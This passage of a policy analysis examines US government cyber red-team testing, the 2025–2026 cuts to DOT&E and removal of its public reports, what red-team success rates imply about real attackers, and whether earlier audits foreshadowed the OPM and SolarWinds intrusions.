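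### What the public versions leave out

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report covers the F-22 fighter and the EA-37B electronic-attack aircraft, but leaves their ability to survive a cyberattack to classified reports. This doesn't necessarily mean the aircraft did badly, since DOT&E might classify good results too. But DOT&E did say publicly that the Air Force had not collected the data needed to assess DCAPES, its deployment planning system. It can be easier for outsiders to learn that a cyber test was inadequate than to learn the results of an adequate one.

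In its 2018 audit, GAO described attacks but did not name the weapons involved. It did not disclose which program offices it interviewed or which test reports it read, and its drawings show fictitious systems. It planned to give Congress its findings in a classified briefing. One program had fixed only one of 20 known flaws, but because GAO did not name it, people outside the government cannot check whether it has since fixed the rest.

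CISA also withholds names, and it publishes late. It released its account of SILENTSHIELD more than a year after the team broke in, and it coordinated the release with the agency the team had attacked. The delay gave the agency time to make repairs, but it also meant that readers were learning about the agency's defenses as they had been in 2023.

Some inspectors general name the agency they tested and publish the details, as those at Interior and Commerce did. Others, such as Agriculture's, withhold the results of similar tests. The difference seems to depend at least partly on each office's choices, since all of them test civilian agencies under the same general laws.

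The Defense Department also has some control over what others publish about it. It cleared GAO's 2018 audit for release, but in 2026 it told GAO that an entire annual report on the F-35 fighter was controlled unclassified information, so GAO could not release it. That had not happened in two decades of yearly F-35 reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). The department may have had a good reason, but the public can't judge it without seeing the report.

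### DOT&E's public reporting since fiscal 2014

DOT&E's public chapters on military networks have become less informative about results. The fiscal 2014 chapter included an overall compliance figure, a rough detection rate and an explanation of how Transportation Command stopped a red team.

A year later, DOT&E described detection only in words, and its chapters for fiscal 2018 to 2023 gave no detection rate either. The fiscal 2022 chapter reported successful defenses at combatant commands but explained them less fully than the 2014 chapter had explained Transportation Command's. The public list of classified cyber assessments for fiscal 2024 gives only titles and dates.

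DOT&E's reporting on weapons went from general statements in fiscal 2014 to counts of survivable systems in its two latest reports. Those counts combine cyberattack with other threats, so readers can't tell how many of the failures were due to cyberattack.

Around fiscal 2021, the Pentagon introduced a restricted edition of the annual report for lawmakers and its own officials, with more detail than the public one. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the less detailed public version could hinder efforts to fix weapons problems, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*. In December 2022, Congress passed a provision on the importance of keeping the reports available to the public, according to Warren's office (2025).

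The restricted edition can't explain the whole loss of detail, because DOT&E had stopped publishing a figure for detection six years earlier.

### The removal of the annual reports

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. An official said the office had moved the reports to a secure site. Readers need a Common Access Card, the department's identity card, to open the site.

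The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. An official would not say whether future reports would also be available only to cardholders.

POGO concluded that the removal appears to break the law. It cites Section 139, which requires DOT&E to give Congress a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". A second statute it cites is more directly relevant, because it requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website.

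On August 17, POGO found that many of the removed files still opened at their old addresses, and it published its own collection of them. A foreign intelligence service could easily have copied the files, and probably did so years before. Withholding future reports would keep more information from an adversary than removing old ones.

### The 2025 cuts to DOT&E

By the time the reports came down, DOT&E had lost most of its staff. In his order of May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He said these functions slowed weapons deliveries to troops and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, Breaking Defense reported.

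Press accounts put the cut at about half or three-quarters of the staff. An official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians. The new limit of 45 people is 52 percent below that total of 94. The new limit of 30 civilians is 76 percent below the 126 civilian posts that the office was authorized to fill.

Funding has fallen more slowly. The Pentagon comptroller lists $336 million for operational testing in fiscal 2026, only slightly less than the year before, but the request for fiscal 2027 is $112 million, about $224 million less. Congress has required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

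Critics doubted the official reasons for the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were partly a response to DOT&E's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project. This is weak evidence of a motive, but the department has also published little evidence for its own explanation. In a letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross said that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no justification for the cuts and had not completed an analysis that Congress required.

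Former officials were more divided about the effects. Some thought the cuts might weaken DOT&E's second opinions without affecting safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Others said the services might field weapons sooner but would lose an independent check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

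Cyber was a particular worry. In June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee wrote that the need for independent testing was growing, especially in cyber and electromagnetic warfare (Bertuca (2025), in *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). But the Cyber Assessment Program, which attacks live networks, seems to have kept more of its posts than the rest of the office. GAO published these numbers of authorized civilian posts:

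| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The recovery may be smaller than it looks. The January column totals 45, the limit Hegseth set for civilian and military staff together, so it may include some military posts despite GAO's label. The May column totals only 89, so it must leave out some of the 126 posts.

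The number of posts also doesn't show how many networks the program still attacks. Red teams and assessors from other organizations do most of that work, and the order also ended contractor support for DOT&E. The annual reports would be the best place to find later totals, so their removal makes it harder to measure the effect of the cuts.

### Arguments for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend for a specific flaw in a named weapon, because a patch may take months. Publishing the flaw before then would show an enemy how to attack the weapon while its crew had no defense.

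The department's argument about AI is also reasonable in principle. Someone could always have read 25 years of reports and combined the details by hand, but AI makes that much easier. Old reports can remain useful to an enemy because weapons stay in service for decades. Still, the argument applies better to the reports' details about radars or engines than to their cyber passages, because an entry that leaves the cyber results to a classified report gives an AI system almost nothing to combine.

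A second argument is that organizations cooperate more when testers don't name them publicly. This is plausible for the infrastructure operators that asked CISA to test them, since a company has little reason to volunteer if the results could embarrass it publicly. It is less convincing for federal agencies, because CISA can test them without their consent and FISMA requires the yearly evaluations. Agencies could still be less frank with testers if they expected publicity, but there seems to be no public study of this.

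Naming an agency can improve the evidence. If the Commerce inspector general's report had not named the Census Bureau, readers might not have learned that the bureau disputed how the testers got in.

### Arguments for disclosure

Public reports let people outside the department judge whether security is improving and whether officials' assurances are justified. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, as saying that Congress has "a lot less information to work with" without the reports. That may overstate the effect on Congress, which should still receive them, but lawmakers would find it harder to debate the findings in public or ask outside experts about them.

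Secrecy can also keep information from insiders who need it, such as the weapon designers and program staff in GAO's audit who could not learn about flaws in other systems. But the government could solve much of this problem without publishing anything, by sharing more information among people with clearances.

The cases of unfixed flaws are the best evidence against relying on secret reports alone. In the two weapon programs GAO described and at the agency in SILENTSHIELD, the people responsible knew about serious flaws but did not fix them promptly, and no outsider could ask why.

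Secret reports sometimes do lead to repairs, though, as at the major command that fixed everything within 60 days after its senior leaders took up the findings. Publishing results often doesn't bring improvement. OMB publishes the results of agency security reviews every year, but the share of agencies with effective security programs barely changed between 2020 and 2023.

These cases suggest that the most important factor is whether somebody with authority insists on a repair and checks it. Publicity can create that pressure, especially when Congress responds. In 1986, Congress made DOT&E responsible for live-fire testing after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News. Too few cases are documented to estimate how often public or secret reporting works, and most failures of secret reporting have probably not been disclosed.

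### Figures the government could publish safely

The government could publish much more about its results without naming a system or describing a flaw. The most useful figures would be these:

- **Counts and denominators:** how many systems or networks the teams attacked, in how many they got in, and in how many they reached their objective.
- **Attacker tier:** which level of adversary the team imitated, and whether it began as an insider, a near-sider or a remote user.
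- **Detection:** how often defenders recognized the attack, and how often they did so in time to stop it.
- **Age of unfixed findings:** how many serious flaws remained open after 90 days, a year and longer.

For example, using invented numbers, DOT&E might report that moderate-tier teams attacked 40 networks from outside, got into 22 and reached a mission system in 15, and that defenders recognized the attack in 9 of the 22 before it succeeded. It might add that 60 of the 310 serious flaws found the year before were still unfixed. An attacker would learn very little from this, but Congress could compare the figures with the next year's.

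The government has published figures similar to most of these before. DOT&E has published counts of survivable weapons and, for fiscal 2014, a rough detection rate. GAO gave the range of threat tiers for the tests it studied. The Defense Department's disclosure program has published how many repairs failed. The age of unfixed red-team findings would be the main addition and probably the most sensitive one. From a long average delay, a spy could learn that stolen knowledge of a flaw stays useful, though capable adversaries presumably assume that already.

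Small groups need more care because a table of results by region could reveal which of the roughly one dozen combatant commands did badly. To prevent that, DOT&E could combine several years of results or wait a year before publishing. It should also count a flaw as fixed only after someone has tested the repair, since a deadline would otherwise encourage commands to mark findings as closed without fixing them.

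## What a red-team success rate shows about real attackers

No published statistic shows how often US government red teams break into the systems they attack. Published reports mostly give results in phrases such as "nearly all" and "routinely", and these phrases describe different kinds of success.

| Tests | Published wording or result | Number of tests | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
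| Weapons in development, 2012–2017 | "Nearly all" major programs tested | Not published | Finding a mission-critical vulnerability |
| Systems being acquired, fiscal 2014 | "Nearly every" program tested | 21 systems | Finding a significant vulnerability |
| Live military networks, fiscal 2013 | "Consistently able" to get in | 12 assessments | Getting into networks and exploiting them |
| Live military networks, fiscal 2014 | Every exercise assessed | 12 exercises | An official judgment that at least one mission was at high risk |
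| Acquisition tests and live networks, fiscal 2015 | "Frequently in a position" to degrade missions | 33 tests and 13 assessments | Access that could have degraded a mission |
| One Army red team's events, fiscal 2018 | Objectives met "in most cases" | More than 200 events | Portraying the threat as planned |
| Live military networks, fiscal 2022 | "Routinely" got past outer defenses | 49 assessments, not all of them attacks | Getting past the outer defenses |
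| Live military networks, fiscal 2023 | "Generally successful" once inside | 50 assessments; no count of those where the team got in | Carrying out the attack after getting in |
| SILENTSHIELD, 2023 | Control of the agency's main networks | 1 agency | Control of a network |
| CISA's simpler tests, fiscal 2023 | No overall rate | 143 or 145 assessments | Getting into a network |
| Interior Department data-theft test | No attempt blocked | More than 100 attempts on one system | Sending out fake personal data |

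The first row comes from GAO, and the other military results come from DOT&E's annual reports. An average of the rows would mean little, because a team could find a serious flaw in every system it tested and still reach its objective in only half of them.

DOT&E probably has the data for a better figure. It monitored more than 70 cybersecurity tests across 38 acquisition programs in fiscal 2018 and more than 60 across 36 programs in fiscal 2019. But the records may have gaps. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E said an almost non-stop schedule made it hard for cyber teams to deliver complete data and reports. Seven years later, DOT&E was still trying to replace the red teams' manual record-keeping with automatic data collection.

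### The lower-bound argument

A natural conclusion from these results is that real attackers would succeed at least as often as the testers did. GAO reasoned similarly about vulnerabilities when it said that the Defense Department probably knew of only a fraction of them.

The argument has four premises:

- The testers used methods no more advanced than the real attacker's.
- They had less time than the attacker and worked under more restrictions.
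- They received no help that the attacker could not also get.
- The system they tested has the same weaknesses as the one in use.

If all four are true, a real attacker could do anything the testers did. If one is false, the others may make up for it, but then the conclusion depends on judging which differences matter more. The argument also applies only to attackers who try, so a 90 percent success rate in tests does not mean that 90 percent of systems have intruders in them.

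### Methods and skill

The premise about methods is well supported for attackers working for a capable state. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E reported that most of its red teams worked at the moderate threat tier or below and that none could routinely work at the advanced tier. Most of the acquisition tests it monitored that year included threats "significantly more limited" than it would expect from an advanced adversary. So when one of these teams got in, an advanced state probably had the skill to do the same.

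A red team's success is weaker evidence of what amateurs could do than of what skilled attackers could. Testers mostly used simple tools against weapons, but a professional with simple tools is more dangerous than a beginner with them. Anyone can try a default password, but knowing which of a ship's many computers to try it on may take years of experience. The success of simple methods is therefore better evidence of how weak the systems were than of how many people could have broken in.

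In a fiscal 2015 exercise, a red team needed special tools from two developers to get past a network's defenses, so its success is a lower bound only on what attackers with comparable tools could achieve.

### Time and restrictions

Defense Department officials told GAO that most cybersecurity assessments last from a few days to a few weeks. One weapon test ended early because of outside events, and the team had only 41 hours with the system. A determined adversary could spend months or years. With so little time, testers look for the easiest or most effective way in and may never examine other routes.

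Testers are also kept out of some places. In some weapon tests, for example, classified and contractor networks were off-limits. An attacker who can use every route open to the testers, and others, has at least as good a chance of getting in.

Some artificial conditions could make the testers' job either harder or easier. In several tests, the weapon's connections to other systems were limited or simulated, and one test took place in a laboratory where the team had to simulate outside communications. A simulated connection might lack the real one's weaknesses or its defenses.

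Testers don't have to fear arrest, as criminals and some spies do, and they won't cause a diplomatic dispute if defenders catch them. They may also be allowed to carry on, as in CISA's three-month test of an infrastructure operator. A foreign intelligence officer working from their own country may not worry much about arrest either, but would still want to avoid exposing a valuable tool or source of information, and so might hold back where a red team would continue. The lower-bound argument is therefore more convincing about what real attackers could do than about what they would choose to do.

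### Documents and access given to testers

Program officials' main complaint about the tests' realism was that testers had more information and access than an adversary would. Officials from one program told GAO that testers had asked for detailed design information, and that a test was unrealistic if the program office had to tell testers where to look.

Test organizations and the National Security Agency replied that this help offsets some of the testers' limits on time and money, making a short test more like an attack by a moderate or advanced adversary.

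Breaches of defense contractors suggest that, for some programs, a tester with the design documents may know little that a foreign state doesn't. DOT&E analyzed past breaches affecting several major programs and reported in fiscal 2019 that they had exposed extensive information that could help adversaries degrade important systems and missions. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E had red-team members study how an attacker could combine stolen documents to strengthen an attack. DOT&E did not name the breached programs, so outsiders can't tell how many others are in the same position.

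If testers receive design documents because they are imitating a state that has spent years on espionage, their success doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same, even if they used simple tools. Public accounts rarely specify which documents each team received, so GAO's finding about simple tools is harder to apply to an attacker who starts without inside information.

In fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E, red teams that worked on networks for long periods gave the access they gained to the teams that attacked during exercises. This access was realistic because a red team had gained it by attacking, but the exercise team's results show only what an intruder could do once it had that access.

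Suppose the long-term teams get into 60 percent of networks and the exercise teams reach their objectives in 80 percent of those. The overall success rate is then 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8), but someone who saw only the exercise results might think it was 80 percent. The statement that red teams were "generally successful" once inside likewise does not show how often they succeeded overall, because DOT&E did not publish how often they got inside.

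### Differences between the tested system and the one in use

A weapon may be harder to attack by the time it reaches troops than it was during testing. The operational assessments that GAO studied come late in development, but programs can still fix flaws before fielding. If they fix most of them, the test results overstate how often a real attacker would succeed against the finished weapon.

Programs don't always fix the flaws that red teams find. Repairs may also leave other weaknesses in place, since DOT&E found new vulnerabilities in fiscal 2014 even where managers had worked on the old ones. A weapon can also become easier to attack after fielding as its software becomes obsolete.

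For live networks, the tested system is the one in use, so this premise is usually safer. The main difference is who defends it. In fiscal 2013, for example, red teams mostly faced only local defenders, and might have had less success if regional and national defenders had also taken part. DOT&E thought the absence of those defenders raised questions about how effective they were, but their effectiveness can't be judged from tests they didn't take part in.

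The lower-bound argument is therefore strongest for an advanced state attacking a live military network whose usual defenders all took part in the test, and weakest for an amateur attacking a weapon from outside after the program has had time to make repairs. GAO quoted the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, as reporting in 2013 that "the adversary is in our networks". That fits the argument, but it doesn't show how many attempts the adversary needed.

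### Twenty successes in 20 tests

Even if every attack succeeds, the true success rate is still somewhat uncertain. Suppose red teams attack 20 networks and get into all of them. If the true success rate were 86 percent, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5 percent, and it would be smaller at any lower rate. This gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 86 percent.

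That figure applies only to tests like those 20, with similar teams, time limits and targets. If the testers chose networks they already suspected were weak, we can infer little from it about other networks. The figure also depends on the tests being independent. If the 20 networks were really five groups that shared the same administrators and settings, the evidence might be closer to five successes in five tests. The same calculation would then support only a rate above 55 percent.

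The fiscal 2014 exercises come closest to a published example. DOT&E judged that at least one mission was at high risk in each of the 12 exercises it assessed, which by this method implies a true rate above 78 percent. But 78 percent is a lower bound on how often DOT&E would judge a mission to be at high risk, not on how often an attack would disrupt one. In one of the 12 exercises, Turbo Challenge, defenders kept the red team from affecting missions.

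### A 50 percent chance each week

Longer attacks should succeed more often, but the size of the difference depends on why the shorter ones fail. Suppose a red team has a 50 percent chance of getting into a network in any one week. If the weeks are independent, the chance that it fails for 26 weeks in a row is 0.5^26, or about one in 67 million, so it is nearly certain to get in within six months.

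Now suppose that the team can always find a flaw within a week in half of the networks, and can never find one in the other half. Its average chance of success in the first week is still 50 percent, and it is the same after six months because the extra 25 weeks don't help with the second half.

The truth is probably between these cases. If the team's weekly chance were 95 percent on half of the networks and 5 percent on the others, it would get into about 87 percent of them within six months. A real attacker with that much time would then do much better than a one-week test suggests, but would still fail against about one network in eight.

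There is some evidence that extra time helps attackers. Long operations in the Pacific found serious flaws that years of short exercises had missed. Attackers also get new opportunities as software makers announce vulnerabilities, administrators change settings and new employees arrive. DOT&E concluded in fiscal 2023 that a persistent adversary was "highly likely" to get past any outer defense with enough time, though this was an expert judgment with no number attached.

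But networks differ, and at least two headquarters withstood red teams in fiscal 2022. A single weekly rate for every network would hide such differences. A long attack also gives defenders more chances to notice it, though the detection results suggest they might not.

### Why a failed attack proves less

A red team's success shows that at least one way in existed on the day of the test. If the team fails, there may still have been a way in that it didn't find or couldn't use under the conditions of the test. Another team, or the same team with another month, might have succeeded.

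A red team's success can be stronger evidence that a network is weak than its failure is that the network is strong. Suppose a network is equally likely to be weak or strong, and a red team gets into 60 percent of weak networks and 5 percent of strong ones. A successful break-in raises the chance that the network is weak from 50 to about 92 percent, while a failed attempt lowers it only to about 30 percent.

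The gap shrinks if the red team is better. If a team gets into 95 percent of weak networks, its failure to get into a network would lower the chance that the network is weak from 50 to 5 percent. This is a strong reason to pay for skilled testers, because a poor team's failures are little evidence that a network is secure, even though its successes can still be informative.

A failure is also better evidence when the testers know what stopped them. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E reported that some defenders had allowed only approved programs to run on their networks, which kept the red team from expanding its foothold. Elsewhere, layered defenses made the team take longer and use more advanced capabilities. Those defenses would probably hinder a real attacker too. A network's owner learns much less from a failure if the team just ran out of time.

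### Shortages of red-team staff

The Defense Department's red teams have been short of people for at least a decade. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E said that private companies and the department's own new cyber force were hiring away red-team members. Three years later, DOT&E reported that no red team had been available for several planned assessments and that the best teams had more work than they could handle.

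By fiscal 2019, the problem was also affecting the teams' skills. DOT&E listed eight red teams certified by the National Security Agency that took part in its tests and assessments that year. It said several certified teams had declined in skill so far that it could no longer use them effectively, and that they might lose their certification. DOT&E began sending experts to help them, aiming to have them ready again in fiscal 2020.

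In fiscal 2021, DOT&E compared the red teams' abilities with what the intelligence agencies reported about advanced adversaries. The most frequent gaps were these:

- Too little time on the network.
- Limited sets of tools.
- Weaknesses in tactics and techniques.
- Unrealistic rules about what the attackers could do.
- No plan for a coherent campaign from beginning to end.

More staff would not close all of these gaps, partly because commanders set many of the rules. According to DOT&E, much of the intelligence about advanced adversaries is also so highly classified that test teams can't fully imitate them.

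The shortage continued after the study. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E said companies were offering the best operators high salaries and remote work. It recommended higher pay, faster hiring and more flexible work arrangements. A year later, DOT&E reported that red teams had lost many experienced members over the previous several years and that replacing them would take many years.

The most recent official account, the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, calls for more trained testers and fully staffed red teams to meet growing demand. It also says DOT&E plans to study which kinds of expertise are missing after recent cuts to the department's testing workforce.

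DOT&E pays for many of these teams' operations, so it has an interest in describing them as short of money. But its account is specific and has been consistent under several directors, and it admitted that some certified teams were unusable, which made its own program look bad. If the account is right, advanced adversaries were better equipped than the red teams that got in. That strengthens the argument that the teams' successes are a lower bound on what real attackers could do, and it makes their failures weaker evidence that a system was secure.

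### AI agents and the threat tiers

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, may let attackers work above their former threat tier. For example, someone who before could only run publicly available tools might move from the limited to the moderate tier, without learning much, by using an agent that can write custom malicious software.

This would increase the number of attackers who could repeat the result of an old test. If a moderate-tier team broke into a network in 2016, relatively few attackers could have done the same then, but many more might be able to now if the network still has the same flaws.

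In 2026, Mandiant's system of AI agents found more than 100 critical flaws in two days. Human red teams are limited by time, and an attacker who could find flaws this quickly would need far less of it. But security specialists built the system, and it had access to the source code. The result is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up expert work, but weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with AI.

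AI may also reduce the advantage testers gain from the help they receive. When the Pentagon removed DOT&E's old reports, it argued that AI can combine scattered unclassified details into a profile of a weapon's vulnerabilities. If so, an attacker with modest skills could learn some of what once took a long intelligence effort. The department did not publish an example, so the size of this effect is unknown.

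Red teams may not yet be good at imitating attackers who use AI. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 chapter lists AI-based attack and defense among the subjects in which cyber test teams need more expertise, along with cloud systems, unusual network protocols and radio links. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E started a project to find tools that would automate red teams' work, possibly with AI. If the teams adopt such tools, their results will be a better guide to current attackers but harder to compare with earlier results.

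Defenders can use AI as well. In fiscal 2021, a team led by DOT&E used machine learning to analyze very large amounts of Defense Department network traffic and found previously undetected problems. Attackers may therefore become more capable without succeeding more often, especially on networks whose owners use AI to find and fix their own flaws.

Testers could get more direct evidence on a cyber range by giving one group of beginners an AI agent, leaving a similar group without one, and having both attack identical copies of a defended network. Repeating the test with experienced red teams would show whether AI narrows the gap between the tiers or raises all of them together. The Defense Department does not appear to have published such a comparison.

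## Whether earlier findings predicted the OPM and SolarWinds intrusions

Auditors had reported many of the relevant weaknesses before two of the most damaging known intrusions into federal civilian networks, but their findings did little to show which agencies intruders would enter. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered one of the intrusions in its own networks in 2015. The other reached agencies through SolarWinds software and came to light in December 2020.

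A finding can predict an intrusion in any of three senses:

- **Breach:** someone will break into this organization.
- **Route:** the intruder will get in, or move around, in this way.
- **Notice:** the organization will not notice.

Someone will eventually break into almost any large agency, so an undated warning of a breach can easily be right by luck unless it also specifies how the intruders will get in.

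### What OPM's auditors reported

OPM keeps federal employees' personnel records, and at the time it also oversaw more than two million background investigations a year. Its inspector general had warned since 2005 that hackers could get at its data (GCN, 2016). The findings below come from *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (Esser, 2015), testimony by the inspector general's head of audits, and from two of the inspector general's annual audits, *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2013* and *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014).

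| Fiscal year | Main findings |
|---|---|
| 2007 | OPM lacked security policies and procedures, a "material weakness" (the most serious grade of deficiency). |
| 2009 | It also had no central office able to enforce such policies. |
| 2010 | The paperwork for authorizing systems was incomplete, inconsistent or poor. |
| 2012 | OPM had fixed the authorization problem and begun to centralize security. |
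| 2013 | No system required an identity card as a second proof of identity. OPM had adequately tested the controls on only 34 of 47 systems. |
| 2014 | Eleven of 47 systems had no valid authorization. OPM had no full inventory of its servers and databases and did not adequately monitor all its systems. |

Two of the 11 unauthorized systems hosted more than 65 percent of the systems that OPM ran itself. Two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations, and one belonged partly to the inspector general. The inspector general advised OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, to consider shutting down unauthorized systems, but she shut down none. She later told Congress that a shutdown would have stopped payments to retirees and the issuing of security clearances. Her reason for keeping the systems running was good, but it did not justify leaving their security assessments overdue.

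OPM was improving by one measure. In the 2014 audit, the inspector general downgraded OPM's security management weakness to a "significant deficiency" because the agency had approved a larger central security team.

### The intrusion at OPM

In March 2014, US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that responded to computer emergencies, told OPM that an intruder was taking data from its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months and expelled them on May 27. But on May 7, a second intruder had logged in with the credentials of someone at KeyPoint, a company that did background investigations for OPM. OPM didn't know about the second intruder, who remained in the network after the first was expelled.

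According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), the second intruder took background-investigation files in July and August 2014, took 4.2 million personnel files that December from an Interior Department data center that held them for OPM, and took fingerprint data around March 26, 2015. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that the background files covered more than 21.5 million people, that the fingerprints belonged to 5.6 million, and that the theft was widely attributed to hackers working with the Chinese government.

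OPM discovered the intrusion on April 15, 2015. The dwell time depends on what counts as the start. It was a little over 11 months counting from the KeyPoint log-in, or 16 months counting from December 2013, when the committee says the first activity related to the theft of these records took place. GAO puts it at 14 months or more.

### How well the audits matched the intrusion

Weak log-ins are the clearest match between the earlier findings and the intrusions. By the end of fiscal 2014, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required an identity card to get onto the network, but none of its 47 major applications required one. OPM did not adopt two-factor authentication for remote log-ins until early 2015. At a June 2015 House Oversight Committee hearing, published as *OPM Data Breach* (2017), US-CERT's director, Ann Barron-DiCamillo, testified that this change had shut the intruder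 out. The committee's majority agreed. But the intruder seems to have taken the fingerprint data in late March, so the change either took effect gradually or did not close every way in at once.

The auditors' criticism of OPM's monitoring also held true for most of the intrusion. An audit found that in 2014, the tool OPM used to connect signs of an attack received data from only 80 percent of its major systems. The same audit noted that OPM reported incidents to US-CERT within an hour, but OPM could report only the incidents it had detected. By April 2015, though, OPM had improved enough to find the intruder itself. It noticed odd encrypted traffic with a decryption tool it had installed in December, according to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

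The missing authorizations match the breach less closely. They drew much of the attention afterward, but no public evidence shows that a lapsed authorization helped the intruder. The inspector general later wrote that lacking an authorization "does not necessarily mean that a system is insecure" but does make undiscovered flaws much more likely, according to GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017).

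The auditors had found that some security agreements with contractor-run systems had expired, but they did not predict that the intruder would use a contractor's credentials to enter OPM's own network. Investigators reported that they did not know how the intruder got those credentials.

The 2014 audit's timing also limits what it could have predicted. The inspector general published it on November 12, 2014, after the intruder had taken the background files and 33 days before the theft of the personnel files. The auditors worked at OPM from April to September, while the second intruder was in the network. They were checking controls, not hunting for intruders, so it isn't surprising that they missed this one.

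The best warning came from the first intruder, who took manuals describing OPM's servers and was getting close to the background-investigation data when OPM acted. This intrusion showed OPM which data was at risk, more specifically than any audit had, about three months before the second intruder began taking that data.

In *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the House Oversight Committee's majority concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to heed repeated recommendations from the inspector general. The committee's Democrats rejected parts of the report, saying it contained factual errors and put too little blame on contractors. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *In re* (2019) let federal employees sue OPM for damages, partly because they had alleged that OPM knew of its security weaknesses from its audits and refused to fix them. The court had to assume at that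 stage that the allegations were true, so its ruling does not establish that they were.

### Two contractors that passed their reviews

Favorable reviews also failed as predictions. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, testified that his company had always held valid authorizations from OPM and Homeland Security. In August 2014, at OPM's request, KeyPoint invited a Homeland Security team to test its network. The team ran penetration tests from inside and outside the network and found some problems, which were resolved before it left, but no malicious software.

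In September, a US-CERT team that hunts for intruders found sophisticated malicious software on two KeyPoint computers. Commercial antivirus programs could not detect it. According to Krebs on Security, intruders had put malicious software on a KeyPoint server on June 5. If this was the same intrusion, the August testers had worked on a network that intruders had already broken into. Hess said that the software had not worked properly and that KeyPoint had no evidence of stolen personal data. OPM still decided to notify more than 48,000 federal workers that their information might have been exposed.

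The two teams had different jobs, and a network's owner needs threat hunters rather than penetration testers to find out whether an intruder is currently inside.

The other contractor, USIS, also did background investigations for OPM. OPM visited it in May 2014 and approved its security plans as part of that year's review. USIS discovered an attack on its systems in June. Two cases can't show how often authorized systems are breached, but they show that the auditors' preferred remedy for OPM, a current authorization for every system, would not have guaranteed security.

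### The poisoned update from SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, software that many agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders got into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. They hid malicious code in updates to Orion. Although installing updates promptly usually makes organizations safer, customers who installed these updates gave the intruders a possible way into their networks.

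An estimated 18,000 customers received the compromised software, HSToday reported. The intruders then targeted far fewer of them. They gained access to the networks of nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). The victims included the departments of the Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) attributes the SolarWinds attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

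FireEye, a private cybersecurity company and SolarWinds customer, found and reported the malicious code in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its red teams' tools.

### Warnings about suppliers before SolarWinds

Days later, on December 15, GAO published *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020), a report on how 23 large civilian agencies managed the risk that a supplier's product might be unsafe. Few had put any of seven basic practices in place, and none had fully adopted them all. GAO made 145 recommendations, according to its later report *Federal Government Needs to Urgently Pursue Critical Actions*.

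GAO finished its audit several months before the SolarWinds intrusion became public, according to Nextgov's *GAO Issues ‘Wake-Up Call’ Report on Agencies’ Lax Supply Chain Security Management* (2020), so the report wasn't written with hindsight. But the intruders had been inside SolarWinds since 2019. The report therefore described an existing danger rather than predicting a future one, although nobody in the government was known to have recognized it.

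In 2012, GAO said that the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Justice had not done enough about supply chain risks, according to Federal News Network's *Three agencies fall short in assessing IT supply chain risks* (2012). The SolarWinds intruders later entered all three, so this earlier warning matches the victims more closely. The match is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems, because departments that handle law enforcement and nuclear weapons attract both auditors and foreign spies.

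GAO anticipated the route of the SolarWinds intrusion only in general terms. It warned about risks from suppliers, but an agency that reviewed its suppliers more carefully would probably still have trusted an official update from an established company. HSToday reported that agencies that hadn't adopted practices for managing supplier risk mostly blamed a lack of federal guidance, and that several were waiting for a government council to issue some. Red-team tests were also of little help because they seldom covered supply chains.

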